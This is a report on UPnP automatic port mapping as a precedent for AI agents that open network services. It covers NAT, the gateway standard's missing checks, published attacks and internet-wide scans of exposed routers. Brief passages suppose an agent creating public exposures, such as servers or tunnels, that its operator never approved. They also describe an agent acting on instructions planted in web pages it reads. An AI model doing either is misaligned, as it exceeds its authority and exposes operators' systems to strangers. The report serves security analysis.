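# UPnP Automatic Port Mapping as a Precedent for AI Agents That Open Their Own Network Services

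## Background: port forwarding, UPnP and AI agents that open network services

Universal Plug and Play (UPnP) is a family of networking protocols from the late 1990s that lets devices on a local network find and control one another without manual setup. Through one part of UPnP, a games console or file-sharing program can instruct a home router to accept connections from the internet and pass them to a device in the house, even if the router's owner doesn't know. Manufacturers began building this feature into home routers in 2001, so we now have about 25 years of experience with software that opens network services for itself.

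AI agents have more recently gained a similar ability. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands and calling tools. Some of those commands can start a web server, create a cloud account or make a private machine reachable from outside. An agent may take such a step in the middle of a longer job without anyone approving that specific step. Whether UPnP is a useful precedent depends on the details of both, starting with how a home router handles traffic from outside.

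### Addresses, ports and translation

Every device that communicates over the internet needs an IP address, a number that other machines use to send it data. One device runs many programs at once, so each packet (the small unit in which data travels) also carries a port number, between 0 and 65535, that identifies the receiving program. A web server usually listens on port 80 or 443, while a game may use any of thousands of others.

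IPv4, the older but still common version of the internet's addressing system, has too few addresses for every device to have its own. Internet providers therefore tend to give each household one public address, which the router shares among the devices inside. Each device also has a private address that works only within the home. This sharing technique is called network address translation (NAT), and Microsoft's *Overview of Network Address Translation (NAT) in Windows XP* describes the steps. For example, a laptop with the private address 192.168.2.5 might request a web page from its own port 50000. The router intercepts the packet, picks a free port on its public side, such as 61000, and records in a table that replies from this web server to public port 61000 go to port 50000 on the laptop. It then replaces the laptop's address and port in the packet with its own and sends the packet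 on. When the web server replies to port 61000, the router finds the matching table entry, puts the laptop's address and port back, and delivers the reply.

The laptop's request is an outbound connection because a device inside the network started it, even though data then flows both ways. An inbound connection starts from a machine on the internet. When its first packet arrives, the table has no matching line and nothing in the packet shows which device in the house should receive it, so the router discards it. NAT was meant to let devices share an address, but as a side effect it gave households a crude barrier against strangers. The barrier varied between routers. Microsoft's *Network Address Translators* (2001), a note for game developers, warned that some routers checked where certain incoming packets came from before forwarding them and others did not.

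An exposure is a service that outsiders can reach from the public internet, whether or not it requires a password. A device behind NAT normally has no exposures until a person or program adds a port mapping to the router's table. A port mapping is a standing entry that sends connections arriving at a public port to a chosen device and port on the internal network. Creating one by hand is called port forwarding.

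### Port forwarding by hand

Browsing the web needs only outbound connections, so most people never notice NAT. But many games connect players' machines directly to one another, and some players host games on a computer at home, so at least one machine has to receive a connection it did not start. In 2001 Microsoft told developers that there was no way to run a true peer-to-peer session between arbitrary users behind arbitrary NATs. Developers have since found workarounds, such as having both machines send outbound packets at about the same moment so that each router already has a table entry for the other machine, but this method fails with stricter routers.

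The Nintendo Switch, for example, tests its owner's network and grades the NAT from A to F. According to Nintendo's support site, A is the best grade for peer-to-peer play, and F means that peer-to-peer communication failed. Nintendo's *Unable to Connect With Others Online (Errors During Match-Making Process)* tells people who are online but cannot join matches to check that grade.

One remedy is to forward ports by hand, and Nintendo explains how. The console's owner first uses a computer or phone to look up that device's IP address, the subnet mask and the address of the gateway, which is the router that connects the home network to the internet. The owner then gives the console a fixed address, because a port mapping points to one address and stops working if the console's address changes. Nintendo says to add 20 to the last part of the computer's address, so that 192.168.2.5 becomes 192.168.2.25,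 and to try adding 30 or 40 if the connection test fails. The owner also enters the subnet mask and gateway address on the console. Next, the owner opens the router's settings page and finds the port forwarding form, which may be under "firewall", "virtual server", "security" or "applications and gaming", depending on the maker. The owner enters a name, the protocol (UDP, which many games use), the console's new address and a range of ports, then turns the rule on and saves it.

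Nintendo's support page tells customers to forward ports 1024 to 65535 to the console, which is 64,512 of the 65,536 possible ports. Nintendo adds that each customer must decide what security their network needs, but a person copying numbers from a support page is poorly placed to judge that. The manual step that automatic port mapping replaced was therefore not a careful review. It mostly slowed the change down and made the user aware of it. Manual forwarding also worked badly in a house with two consoles, because a router can send a given public port to only one device at a time.

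The difficulty of setting up port forwarding by hand cost companies money. Microsoft described customers who switched from dial-up to broadband, found that their games no longer worked behind the new router, and called whichever company they blamed. It warned that these support calls could wipe out a vendor's or retailer's profit. Console owners, game developers, router makers and internet providers all had a reason to want port forwarding set up automatically.

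### UPnP and its gateway profile

UPnP was first meant to make devices easier to connect to a network, not to provide a way through NAT. According to Microsoft's *Universal Plug and Play to Make Network Configuration Easy and Convenient* (1999), the company first discussed the idea publicly in April 1998, at a conference for hardware engineers, and formally introduced it on 7 January 1999 at the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas. It presented UPnP as an extension of the "plug and play" system that had made it easier to add a printer or a sound card to a single PC. For the launch, a Hewlett-Packard manager said that joining a network should be "as simple as plugging in a lamp". *Universal Plug and Play in Windows XP* (Fout, 2001) explains the technology with scenarios that include printers, surveillance cameras, and a bedside alarm clock that resets the heating.

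The UPnP Forum, an industry body, wrote the specifications. Microsoft's documents give different dates for its founding. Fout dates it to 18 October 1999, but Microsoft (1999), which announced the Forum's steering committee on 2 November, puts it in June. The June date looks right, because Microsoft had earlier given notice of an organisational meeting in Redmond on 7 June 1999.

The Forum's committees wrote a separate profile for each type of equipment, and the one for routers is the Internet Gateway Device (IGD) profile. Intel (2001), which led the work, announced it on 4 June 2001. Six weeks later, Microsoft promised built-in support in Windows XP in a press release, *Windows XP and Internet Gateway Devices to Enable Great Broadband Experiences* (2001), which listed online games first among the reasons. ARESCOM, Buffalo, D-Link, Intel, Linksys and NetGear committed to making compatible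 routers. According to the UPnP Forum, its steering committee approved the first IGD standard on 12 November 2001, after a 45-day review by members. Microsoft had planned to release Windows XP before then, on 25 October, and the system's own connection-sharing feature followed a draft, version 0.9.

*WANIPConnection:1 Service Template Version 1.01* (Schmitz, Warrier and Iyer, 2001), written by engineers at Cisco and Intel, is the most relevant of the several documents that make up the UPnP standard. It defines the service that holds a router's port mappings. In outline, a program on the local network finds the gateway, checks which requests it accepts, and sends a request for a mapping, which the gateway adds to its table. The owner of the Switch doesn't have to type anything. UPnP cannot help where the internet provider runs its own additional layer of NAT, because the home router has no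 control over the provider's table.

In *UPnP-Enabled Router NTK*, a reviewer at the home-networking site SmallNetBuilder was nervous about software that opened holes in a router's firewall, and asked, "Would it tell me what it was doing? Could I control it?" Both are good questions to ask about an AI agent too.

The Forum adopted a second version of the gateway standard in 2010 and deprecated the original on 30 March 2015, but the original remained in use in homes. In March 2026 a writer for the electronics site Hackaday examined a router that was still advertised on the network as a version 1 gateway. Current products also rely on UPnP. The router maker eero tells Xbox owners with connection trouble to turn on UPnP in an app, and to forward ports manually only if that fails.

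### Who opens an exposure

In this report, the requester is the device, program or agent that asks for an exposure, and the operator is the person or organisation responsible for the network, account or machine that becomes reachable. In a home with UPnP, the requester might be a games console, and the operator would be whoever looks after the router. When a company runs an AI agent on a rented cloud server, the agent is the requester and the company is the operator.

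A service can become open to the internet in three ways. A person may open it, as the Switch owner does by filling in the router's form. A product's default settings may open it, so that a device ships or a program installs with the service already listening to the internet, and the operator may never learn that there was a choice. Or software may open it while running, without anyone telling it to open one. A BitTorrent client does this when it requests that the router forward a port to it. An agent would do it too if it was told to show a colleague a draft website and did so by starting a server and opening a tunnel (a connection made from inside a network that lets outsiders reach in).

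A self-provisioned exposure is one that software creates without the operator's approval of that particular exposure. Someone who turns on UPnP in the eero app has agreed that devices may open ports, but has not specifically approved port 3074 for the Xbox or whatever port a cheap camera requests next month. Similarly, an operator who gives an agent general permission to run commands has not approved each exposure those commands create. If the operator tells the agent to put a named site on the public internet, the exposure is not self-provisioned, because the operator asked for it.

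Approval also has to come from the right person. The Hackaday writer needed some open ports on a temporary network whose router he could not log in to. He used a small utility to send the UPnP requests himself and opened one port for an hour. He chose that exposure deliberately, but whoever was responsible for the router had no say in it.

### Two UPnP failures that people confuse

"UPnP is insecure" can refer to requests that reach the gateway from outside the home or to requests from inside it, and the gateway standard treats the two differently. The original standard, republished as ISO/IEC (2008), does not recommend access to the gateway's services from outside the home unless the maker has added adequate authentication and access control. For requests from inside, it lists access control and the authentication of users and devices as outside its scope.

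A router that opens a port because a program or device on the local network asked it to is working as the standard intends. The weakness is the premise that anything on the local network may open the network to the internet. Microsoft called this an "open trust model" and noted that any application on the private network has access to all of the router's port mappings, including those made by other applications. If a program leaves without deleting its mapping, the mapping stays until the user, who may not know it exists, removes it. The second version of the standard kept the premise for the most common case, in which an application maps ports for itself. *InternetGatewayDevice:2 Device Template Version 1.01* (Iyer, Warrier and colleagues, 2010) defined a "Public" role for such applications, which requires no authentication.

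An open control interface is a router fault in which the part of the router that accepts mapping requests, which should accept them only from local devices, accepts them from the whole internet. An outsider with no access to the home network can then request mappings into it. The people who wrote the standard had advised against exposing the interface this way. *Security Flaws in Universal Plug and Play* (Moore, 2013) traced the fault to misconfiguration by more than 1,500 vendors and estimated that about 17 million addresses were affected. The exposure came from product defaults, not from requests by consoles or BitTorrent clients.

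Moore's report shows how UPnP's security flaws can be confused with automatic port mapping. It covers programming errors in UPnP software and control interfaces open to the internet, and mentions automatic port forwarding for BitTorrent as an example of ordinary use. However, it advised switching off UPnP altogether on internet-facing equipment. That was sensible for owners who could not tell a sound router from a faulty one, but it also made it easy to misread the scan figures as findings about automatic port mapping. A router with a properly closed control interface still grants every mapping that a local program requests, and a router with an open control interface can be in a house where no program has ever requested a port.

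What we can predict about AI agents from the UPnP record depends on which of the two failures caused most of the harm. If it was open control interfaces, the closest parallel is a company that ships agent software with its control panel open to the internet, and the record offers little evidence about agents that open services in the course of their work. Harm from port mappings that worked as designed would be a more direct precedent, because a device or program inside the network, like an agent, used authority it actually had, and the operator had not approved the result.

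## How the UPnP gateway standard works and what early demonstrations showed

Both UPnP failures involve the same request, AddPortMapping. A games console at home and an attacker in another country would each send it to the router, and a router with an open control interface would grant it in either case. Tracing one such request shows which checks the first gateway standard included and which it left out.

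### How a device gets its port

DShield's *UPnP Problems*, a note on a network-security site, gives the example of a network camera that uses UPnP to find the router and have it forward outside connections to the camera's built-in web server. The owner could then watch the front door from work. Suppose the camera has the private address 192.168.2.40 and its web server listens on port 80. The router's address is 192.168.2.1 on the home network and 203.0.113.7 on the internet.

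The camera first has to find the router, following steps that the UPnP Device Architecture (Microsoft, 2000) defines for all UPnP equipment. It sends a short search message to the address 239.255.255.250 on UDP port 1900. This is a multicast address, so one message reaches every device on the network that is listening there. All UPnP devices must listen, and any that match the search must reply. The router's reply contains a web address where the camera can download more information. Routers also announce themselves at intervals, so a device can find one by waiting.

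That web address holds the device description, a file that gives the router's maker and model and lists its services. For each service, the file gives the address of a second file, the service description, which lists the commands the service accepts and the arguments (the values the sender fills in) for each command. The device description also gives a control address, where the commands are sent. The camera usually needs the WANIPConnection service, which Schmitz and colleagues defined in 2001, or a sister service that many DSL routers use. In this exchange the camera is the control point, which is UPnP's term for a program that sends commands.

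The camera then sends AddPortMapping to the control address. The router either adds the mapping to its table and confirms it, or returns an error code. The command travels over HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. UPnP reused existing web technology where it could, and as a side effect, a browser could send such a command too.

### What the request contains

AddPortMapping has eight arguments. For the camera, they might look like this:

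| Argument | What it sets | Camera's value |
|---|---|---|
| Remote host | The outside address that may connect; empty means any address | Empty |
| External port | The port on the router's public side | 8080 |
| Protocol | TCP or UDP | TCP |
| Internal port | The port on the receiving device | 80 |
| Internal client | The address of the receiving device | 192.168.2.40 |
| Enabled | Whether the mapping is active | Yes |
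| Description | A free-text label | Front door camera |
| Lease | Seconds until the mapping expires; 0 means never | 0 |

Once the router accepts this request, a connection from anywhere to port 8080 on 203.0.113.7 reaches port 80 on the camera. The standard is written on the assumption that if the router has a firewall, the router will adjust it to allow the connection. The owner can now watch the front door from work, but anyone else who finds the address can also reach the camera's login page, or the camera itself if it has no login.

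If the remote host argument contained the office's address, the router would drop connections from everywhere else. But Schmitz and colleagues required router makers to support only the empty value, which allows connections from any address, and defined an error code for routers that accept nothing else. Setting the external port to 0 sends traffic on every public port without its own mapping to one device, so a single request could expose about as much as following Nintendo's advice to forward 64,512 ports by hand. Router makers did not have to support this option either.

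If a second camera requests port 8080, the router returns a conflict error and the camera can try 8081. If the first camera repeats its request, the router overwrites the old entry with the new values.

### What the first standard left out

The eight arguments of an AddPortMapping request describe the mapping, not the requester, and include no password, key or signature to prove who sent it. None of the nine errors that the standard lists for this request means that the requester lacks permission. Hemel (2006), in *Universal Plug and Play*, tested a ZyXEL router that let its owner forbid changes through UPnP. The router refused forbidden requests with a general failure code.

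No step in the exchange waits for the owner's approval. UPnP gives a device at most 30 seconds to answer a command, and a router has no screen, so it would have had to prompt the owner on another device and get a reply within that time. The designers could have allowed for slower answers, for instance by letting the router hold a request as pending, but the standard has no such state for port mappings.

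A device can also request a mapping for a different device, because the internal client argument can hold any address on the home network. Schmitz and colleagues wrote that mappings could come from "any control point on the residential network". Another sentence describes the router as listening "on behalf of a specific client", but Hemel pointed out that the text never makes clear whether that client has to be the requester. Any local program can also delete a mapping that another program depends on if it knows the mapping's remote host, external port and protocol, because the delete command requires nothing else.

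The standard made it possible to detect a new mapping but did not require anyone to be told. Programs can subscribe to updates from the router, but the only update about the mapping table is the number of entries in it. If the count rose from four to five, a subscribed program would have to read the table entry by entry to find the new mapping. It could then show the owner the mapping's description, but the requester writes that description and can leave it blank or make it false, so a camera could describe itself as a printer.

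Port mappings did not have to expire. Schmitz and colleagues gave each mapping a lease in seconds, after which the router deletes it. If a program requests 1,500 seconds and checks 500 seconds later, the router reports about 1,000 left. A program that still needs the port has to renew the mapping shortly before the lease ends. But a lease of 0 never expires, and routers did not have to support any other kind. The standard has a specific error code for routers that grant only permanent mappings. Manufacturers decided whether these mappings survived a restart.

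This is odd, because the UPnP Device Architecture required a device's announcement of itself to include a time limit, after which other devices should assume that it has gone. Microsoft wanted a device to be able to leave a network "without leaving any unwanted state behind". If the camera's owner throws it away, its announcement expires, but the port mapping can stay in the router and apply to whichever device next receives the address 192.168.2.40.

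All this comes from the specification, which shows what a compliant router could do. Manufacturers were free to add checks, and finding out how many did would require evidence from the products themselves.

### What the designers had in mind

Neither document's table of contents lists a section on security, so we have to infer the threat model (the designers' view of who might attack, and from where) from the rest. The home network was treated as friendly and the internet as hostile. Any program that could reach the router from inside was presumably there because someone in the household had installed it, and the router was meant to help it. The standard mentions "security conscious users", who can switch individual mappings off, but it gives them no way to decide in advance which programs may request one.

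This assumption made some sense for a family with one computer in 2001. A hostile program on that computer could already read the family's files and make outbound connections to its author, so an extra open port might have added little risk. The assumption fits less well with Microsoft's ambitions for UPnP, which included small businesses and "public spaces", because the devices on a café's local network, for example, belong to strangers.

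UPnP let programs work behind a home router, and Hemel, although a critic, described the benefits fairly. Microsoft's MSN Messenger used UPnP to receive video, voice and files from other users. Without UPnP, an internet phone behind a router might carry sound in only one direction, because the router would discard the other party's incoming packets. Each program could request any free port, so several people in a house could use the same program at once. A properly written program closed its port when it finished. The standard was also written for permanent services, such as a home web server, which partly explains why it allowed mappings with no expiry.

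Hemel argued that security and zero configuration were incompatible by definition, because any form of security requires someone to set something up. This is true of only some of the missing safeguards. Proof of identity requires someone to introduce a trusted camera to the router, and approval by the owner requires interrupting the owner. But a router can check which address a request came from and refuse mappings to any other address without the owner configuring anything. It can also impose a time limit by itself. Hemel's own list of quick repairs included restricting each machine to mappings for itself, and he noted that NAT-PMP, a rival protocol that came out of Apple's work, already did this. Later versions of the standard added a few of the missing safeguards.

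### Requests for other machines

Between 2006 and 2019, several researchers tested the designers' assumptions on real equipment. A successful demonstration proves that an attack is possible on the routers tested, under the test conditions. It doesn't measure how many homes have such a router or how often anyone attacks one, and researchers tend to choose equipment they own or expect to fail.

Hemel showed that one machine on a home network could have the router expose a second machine to the internet without the second machine taking part or being notified. This contradicted the assumption that local devices request only the access they need themselves. He reported that nearly all gateways granted such requests. A program on somebody else's laptop could therefore expose a file server that its owner meant only for the household, or for a small office using the same consumer equipment.

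He also found a more serious fault. Some routers let a program name a machine elsewhere on the internet as the internal client. The router then forwarded incoming traffic to that machine, and the traffic appeared to come from the router's owner. An attacker could use this to hide behind a stranger's connection or to divert mail meant for a server in the house. This was a programming error, since the standard describes the internal client as a machine on the home network. Hemel traced it to software that the chip maker Broadcom supplied for several brands of router. At least one manufacturer, US Robotics, had fixed its own copy by March 2005, but the fix had not reached Broadcom or the other brands. The fix also made US Robotics' router reject mappings to the network's broadcast address. The standard required routers to support those mappings, so the fixed router no longer strictly complied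 with it.

Hemel's table covers seven models from five manufacturers, some with several software versions. He marked four models as having the fault, although one was only a wireless access point, on which port mappings had no practical use. UPnP was on by default in all but the ZyXEL. One Linksys model rejected even the ordinary requests that his test programs sent. He tested as many devices as he could get, which was reasonable for finding faults but makes the results a poor estimate of how common they were. The Alcatel SpeedTouch 510 gives some hint of scale, since it was long the default Ethernet modem of the main Dutch telephone company. It had UPnP on and offered no way to turn it off from its settings page.

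All of Hemel's attacks start from inside the local network, and he acknowledged that an attacker who is already there may control the machines anyway. He replied that reconfiguring the router took no special privileges, that the changes often survived a restart, and that a reconfigured router was much harder to detect than an infected computer, especially if the router was following the standard. His reply is convincing about persistence, because someone can clean the infected computer and still leave the opening it created. It is weaker on how much an attacker gains at the start, because malicious software on a computer can connect outward without any port mapping.

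### Requests that start on a web page

GNUCITIZEN, a group of security researchers, largely answered the objection in January 2008 by showing that an attacker outside the network could use a victim's browser inside it. On 10 January, *BT Home Flub Pwnin The BT Home Hub (5)* (pagvac, 2008) described an attack that relied on a flaw in the web pages of a router that the British telephone company BT supplied to its customers. Within days, the group had a version that needed no flaw in the router, which GNUCITIZEN's *Hacking The Interwebs* describes. When a person visits a malicious page, Flash, the plug-in that most browsers then used for animation and video, sends the router an AddPortMapping request in the background. The router grants the request because it comes from a computer in the house.

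The demonstration showed that a request from inside the network does not always reflect a decision made there. The router followed the standard and the owner's computer was not infected, but a stranger on the internet had used that computer's position on the network to make the request. GNUCITIZEN blamed a "combination of design problems" rather than a bug, and gave this as its reason for publishing without first going to a vendor. This is the most useful of the early demonstrations for the comparison with AI agents, because an agent that reads web pages can also act from a trusted position on instructions that a stranger wrote.

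People disagreed about who was at fault. pdp, the group's pseudonymous founder, argued in *Flash UPnP Attack FAQ* (2008) that the main version of the attack used Flash exactly as documented and that Adobe, its maker, had done nothing wrong. Several readers replied that a plug-in should not send such requests to a private address. The UPnP Forum agreed with them, attributing the problem to Flash's ability to alter web requests. Its statement was published with *UPnP enabled by default in multiple devices* (2008), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for security flaws. The Forum added that it had standardised an access control system for UPnP in November 2003, but that manufacturers had not adopted it. Both sides had a point, since Flash let the stranger's request through and the router could not tell it from one the owner wanted.

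Adobe changed Flash in April 2008 so that it checked for permission before sending such requests to another site. This closed that route on computers whose owners installed the update, but it did not change the routers.

GNUCITIZEN wrote that 99% of home routers were vulnerable, but it had not measured this. The group had tried the attack on several models, found all of them vulnerable, and extended the result to every router that supported UPnP. Readers of the FAQ soon listed routers from Sitecom, Netgear, Draytek and Belkin that had arrived with UPnP switched off, and one reader had a cheap modem without the feature. The CERT Coordination Center's notice neither confirms nor refutes the figure. Of the 96 vendors it covers, it marks only NEC as affected and eight as unaffected, and it lists the status of nearly all the others as unknown.

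The attack also had limits that the percentage did not reflect. The page had to guess the router's address, which Van Horenbeeck (2008), in *Flash UPNP attack vector*, called trivial on most home networks because the router usually has one of a few standard addresses. A reader of the FAQ raised a more substantial doubt, arguing that a port mapping to an ordinary Windows computer achieves little if the computer offers no service on that port or has its own firewall. pdp answered that an attacker could expose the router's settings page instead, and that some models accepted more damaging commands, such as changing which server looks up web addresses for the household. Another reader, apparently a developer of UPnP software, countered that only badly written router software would accept such changes. The harm therefore depended on the router model and on what the open port gave access to. When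 asked for real cases, pdp knew of nobody using the attack at the time but expected criminals to adopt it within weeks or months.

GNUCITIZEN's advice was to turn UPnP off. pdp conceded that this would be hard on people who could not set up port forwarding themselves.

*A Fox in the Hen House* (Squire, 2008), presented on 8 August 2008 at Black Hat, a large security conference, gave demonstrations involving the gateway profile and explained why they worked. The title refers to the assumption at issue, that nothing harmful is already inside the network. Hemel had attacked the same assumption two years earlier, and the 2001 standard was still current.

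### Requests from the internet

The attacks described so far all needed some foothold inside the home network, even if it was only an open browser window. The standard also relied on outsiders being unable to reach the control address. On 20 January 2008, pdp (2008) wrote in *UPnP The Saga Continues* that in many cases outsiders could reach it, and that an attacker needed only the device's internet address and no action by the victim.

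Daniel Garcia brought this problem to a wider audience on 5 August 2011 in a 20-minute talk at the DEF CON hacking conference. According to the talk's summary, DEF CON's *UPnP Mapping* (2011), most earlier attacks had come from the local side of the router, while Garcia's came from the internet side. He released a tool that sent port mapping requests to routers over the internet. If a router accepted them, an outsider could look for machines on the home network and connect to them, or relay traffic back out to the internet under the owner's address. The technology news site Softpedia reported in *Remote UPnP Scanner Puts Home Routers at Risk of Abuse* that whole series of routers and cable modems from large manufacturers were vulnerable.

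This is the open control interface, which accepts the same AddPortMapping request that the camera sends. Two months after the talk, Allar (2011) reported in CERT vulnerability note VU#357851 that some routers "incorrectly accept" UPnP requests from the internet. These routers needed to reject such requests, and a rule that each device may map only to itself would not have fixed the problem.

Allar gave the fault a base score of 9.4 out of 10 because an attacker anywhere could use it without a password. That score measures how bad the fault is for someone who has it, so it can mislead people about how common the fault is. The scoring system has a separate field for the share of systems affected, which Allar left undefined. The field for how far attack methods have developed reads "proof of concept", meaning that a working demonstration existed. The public evidence in 2011 established a severe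 fault in some popular products, but not how many were exposed. Because the fault was visible from the internet, researchers could later count exposed products by scanning, which they could not do for mappings that programs requested from inside the network.

### A second route through the browser

Adobe's 2008 fix closed one path from a web page to the router. *Eradicating Attacks on the Internal Network with Internal Network Policy* (Afek, Bremler-Barr and Noy, 2019) showed that another path, which did not need Flash, was open eleven years later. Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which restricts what a page from one site can do with another site. Before a page can send another site an unusual request, such as a UPnP command, the browser has to ask that site for permission, which a home router would not normally give.

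The policy identifies a site partly by its name, and the owner of a name can change the address it points to. In the 2019 attack, the malicious site's name led first to the attacker's server, which gave permission, and then to the victim's router. The browser treated both as the same site and delivered the AddPortMapping request. The page could not rely on reading the router's answer, but it only needed the router to create the mapping. The attacker could then connect to the home network directly, though taking over a device there would still require a weakness in it, such as an easily guessed password.

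The assumption that browsers would keep the web and the home network apart failed. UPnP's designers had not built any such separation themselves, and the router still had no way to check who had composed a request. Afek and colleagues found that 75% of the routers they tested were vulnerable. Internet providers in their region supplied these routers to customers, and many households use what their provider sends, so the sample is more informative than a set of routers a researcher happens to own. But the figure is a share of the tested routers in one region, not of homes, and the attack also requires the victim to visit the malicious page.

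The attack failed against routers whose control address contained a long random identifier, because the page could not guess where to send the command. The researchers still succeeded against routers that randomized only the port number. In its 2008 statement, the UPnP Forum had recommended unpredictable control addresses as a short-term measure while manufacturers adopted proper access control. The measure required nothing of the owner and still worked in 2019 where manufacturers had applied it thoroughly. It protects only against senders that have to guess the address. A program on the home network can request the router's description and read the control address there, as the camera does.

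Afek and colleagues proposed adding the missing check to the browser. Before passing any request from an outside site to a device on the home network, the browser would query the device for permission, and it would block the request if the device did not recognize the query. The researchers chose the browser because it receives updates far more often than a home router does.

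## Internet-wide scans of UPnP routers

Anyone can check from the internet whether a router has an open control interface by sending it the same messages that the network camera sends from inside the home. The first is a search message, which a correctly configured router ignores. If a router replies, the scanner tries to reach its control service. If that works, the scanner can often read the router's table of port mappings. Fewer routers respond at each step, so a single scan can produce several very different totals.

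A router that replies to the search message is a problem even if its control service is closed, though mainly for people other than its owner. An attacker can forge the return address on the search message so that the much longer reply goes to a victim. If enough routers reply at once, the victim's connection fails. Guldenmundt (2026), in *Monitoring and Analyzing SSDP DDoS Amplification Attacks*, set up 17 addresses in the Netherlands that imitated such devices. A typical 94-byte search drew a reply of up to 4,616 bytes, and in 17 days the decoys recorded 1,852 attacks, none of which needed a port mapping.

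### Rapid7's scan of 2012

For his 2013 report for the security company Rapid7, Moore sent a search message to every routable IPv4 address about once a week between 1 June and 17 November 2012. Replies came from 81 million different addresses, or 2.2% of all public IPv4 addresses.

The 81 million total counts addresses, and many internet providers change a household's address from time to time, so a router that received a new address every month would be counted five or six times. Moore checked for this by comparing replies from month to month. The replies usually included details of the device's UPnP software, and over 65 million of the addresses returned the same details for less than a month. He warned that the relative sizes of his figures were more reliable than the absolute ones.

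His numbers give a rough upper limit on how many devices answered at once. If 65 million addresses each answered for at most one month out of five and a half, at most about 12 million of them were answering at an average moment. Even if the other 16 million answered throughout, the total would be about 28 million, roughly a third of the 81 million addresses in the headline figure. The true limit may be somewhat higher, because some addresses probably passed from one exposed router to another.

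Moore estimated the number of open control services separately, by sampling. The addresses that had replied lay in 2.2 million subnets of 256 neighbouring addresses each. In December 2012 he chose 150,000 of these subnets at random, probed all 38.4 million addresses in them for a control service reachable from outside, and found just over 1 million. The full set of subnets was about 14.7 times as large as the sample, so he scaled the count up to 17.25 million. (A sample count of exactly 1 million would give 14.7 million, so "just over" must mean nearly 1.18 million.) Spot checks in other subnets gave a similar ratio.

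The sampling was sound, and the follow-up probably counted few routers twice because it took place within one month. The 17 million estimate is therefore a better guide to the number of devices than the 81 million total. Moore's summary gives about 20% as the share of answering systems that also exposed their control service, but that figure divides the one-month estimate by a total that had built up since June. Among devices answering at any one time, the share was probably over half.

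The 17 million also includes devices other than routers. Printers, cameras and media servers can have UPnP control services, but an outsider who reaches a printer's control service cannot use it to open a port on the router. Moore did not estimate how many of the 17 million could create port mappings.

### Mappings added by outsiders

Moore's scan showed that outsiders could reach these control services. Akamai, which delivers websites and defends them against attacks, later found that some outsiders had used them. Its researchers were examining UPnP devices that had taken part in attacks on Akamai's customers when they noticed port mappings that no household would have requested.

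Akamai's 2018 white paper *UPnProxy* reports that 4.8 million devices answered the search message. About 765,000 of them exposed a vulnerable control service, and 65,000 of those held at least one mapping that an outsider had injected. Akamai identified injected mappings by their destination, an address elsewhere on the internet instead of a device in the home. These routers had the programming error that Hemel described in 2006, which lets an attacker use a router as a relay. Because their control interfaces were exposed to the internet, an attacker could set up the relay from anywhere.

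The attackers almost certainly used automated tools, because Akamai found one destination address in 18.8 million mappings on 23,286 routers, or about 800 per router. The purpose of the relays is less clear. Akamai could see the mappings but not the traffic, and it called its explanations educated guesses. Most of the mappings led to web or DNS servers, which would suit people evading censorship. On 425 routers, mappings led to mail servers, which suggests spam. Many destinations belonged to advertising networks, and Akamai theorized that someone was faking clicks on ads. It also said the relays would make credit card fraud easier, but gave no evidence that anyone had used them for it.

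The second campaign, which Akamai found on 7 November 2018, targeted computers inside the home (Seaman, 2018, *UPnProxy: Eternal Silence*). Of the 3.5 million devices in the pool this time, 277,000 exposed their port mapping controls to the internet. On 45,113 routers, attackers had added mappings to ports 139 and 445, which Windows computers use for file sharing. Each of these mappings had the description "galleta silenciosa", Spanish for "silent cookie".

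Seaman believed that the attackers meant to use EternalBlue, an attack tool stolen from the US National Security Agency, and a similar tool for Linux. Criminals had already used EternalBlue in the WannaCry ransomware outbreak, and Microsoft had issued a fix. Some computers without the fix may have escaped only because NAT kept outsiders from reaching them, and the new mappings removed that protection. Owners were unlikely to notice the injected mappings because the routers' settings pages did not show them, and turning UPnP off did not necessarily delete them.

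Seaman arrived at his figure of 1.7 million exposed machines by counting the different internal addresses in each router's mappings and adding up the counts. The average was 38 per router, more computers than most households own, so many of the mappings probably led nowhere. Seaman said he could not tell whether a machine had been using any given address or whether the attackers had broken into one, so the study documents large-scale exposure but no infected computers.

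### What the scans could not see

These totals don't measure how many ports household devices had requested for themselves. A scanner can read a router's mapping table only if the router exposes its control interface to the internet. If the router doesn't, a scan may still find the camera's port 8080 open, but the result would be the same whether the camera requested the port through UPnP or its owner forwarded it by hand.

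The Chinese security company NSFOCUS found some apparently genuine mappings on routers that had the fault. Its *Annual IoT Security Report 2019-16* describes mapping tables collected in October 2019. About 390,000 devices had a port mapping service open to the internet, and 86,000 had mappings in their tables. NSFOCUS classed 2.4 million of the 3.12 million mappings, or 77%, as malicious. Among the others were mappings with the names of WhatsApp, WeChat and libtorrent, which is file-sharing software. The requester writes the description, so these names could have been false, but NSFOCUS checked where the mappings led and judged them very likely to be genuine.

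NSFOCUS defined malicious mappings broadly. It counted a mapping to a device in the home as an intrusion if it led to a port numbered below 10000. NSFOCUS reasoned that UPnP was for programs that people open and close, such as games and internet calls, and that permanently running services should not use it. But the designers of the original standard also had permanent services in mind, including home web servers. Under NSFOCUS's rule, a mapping that lets someone watch their front door through a camera would count as an intrusion, because the camera's web server listens on port 80. Port 80 was among the five most common destinations, as was port 6881, which BitTorrent programs have traditionally used. The household's own software probably requested some of the mappings that NSFOCUS counted as intrusions. Most were harder to explain that way, since 60% of them led to port 445 or to port 135,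 which is also used by a Windows service.

The tables also provide some evidence of how long injected mappings last. Between 2018 and 2019, the number of addresses with Eternal Silence mappings fell from 40,000 to 17,000. NSFOCUS guessed that some mappings' leases had expired and that others had disappeared when routers restarted. If so, these mappings disappeared without anyone fixing the flaw that had made the injection possible.

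### Later counts

NSFOCUS's *Annual IoT Security Report 2019-15*, which covers the same scan, reports that 2.28 million devices answered the search message, 22% fewer than a year earlier. More than half of the fall came from Russia, where the number dropped from 400,000 to 60,000. NSFOCUS suspected that the Russian authorities had acted but found no confirmation. Meanwhile, the number of exposed smart speakers of one type, made by a South Korean company, rose from fewer than 2,000 to nearly 200,000, so new products were adding to the total as older ones dropped out.

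NSFOCUS could reach the control service on about 1.07 million devices, 46.9% of those that answered. Only 390,000 devices offered port mapping, a little over a third of the 1.07 million. If the same proportion held in 2012, Moore's 17 million devices would include about 6 million routers that could open ports for strangers. This is only a rough estimate, because the mix of products changed over those seven years.

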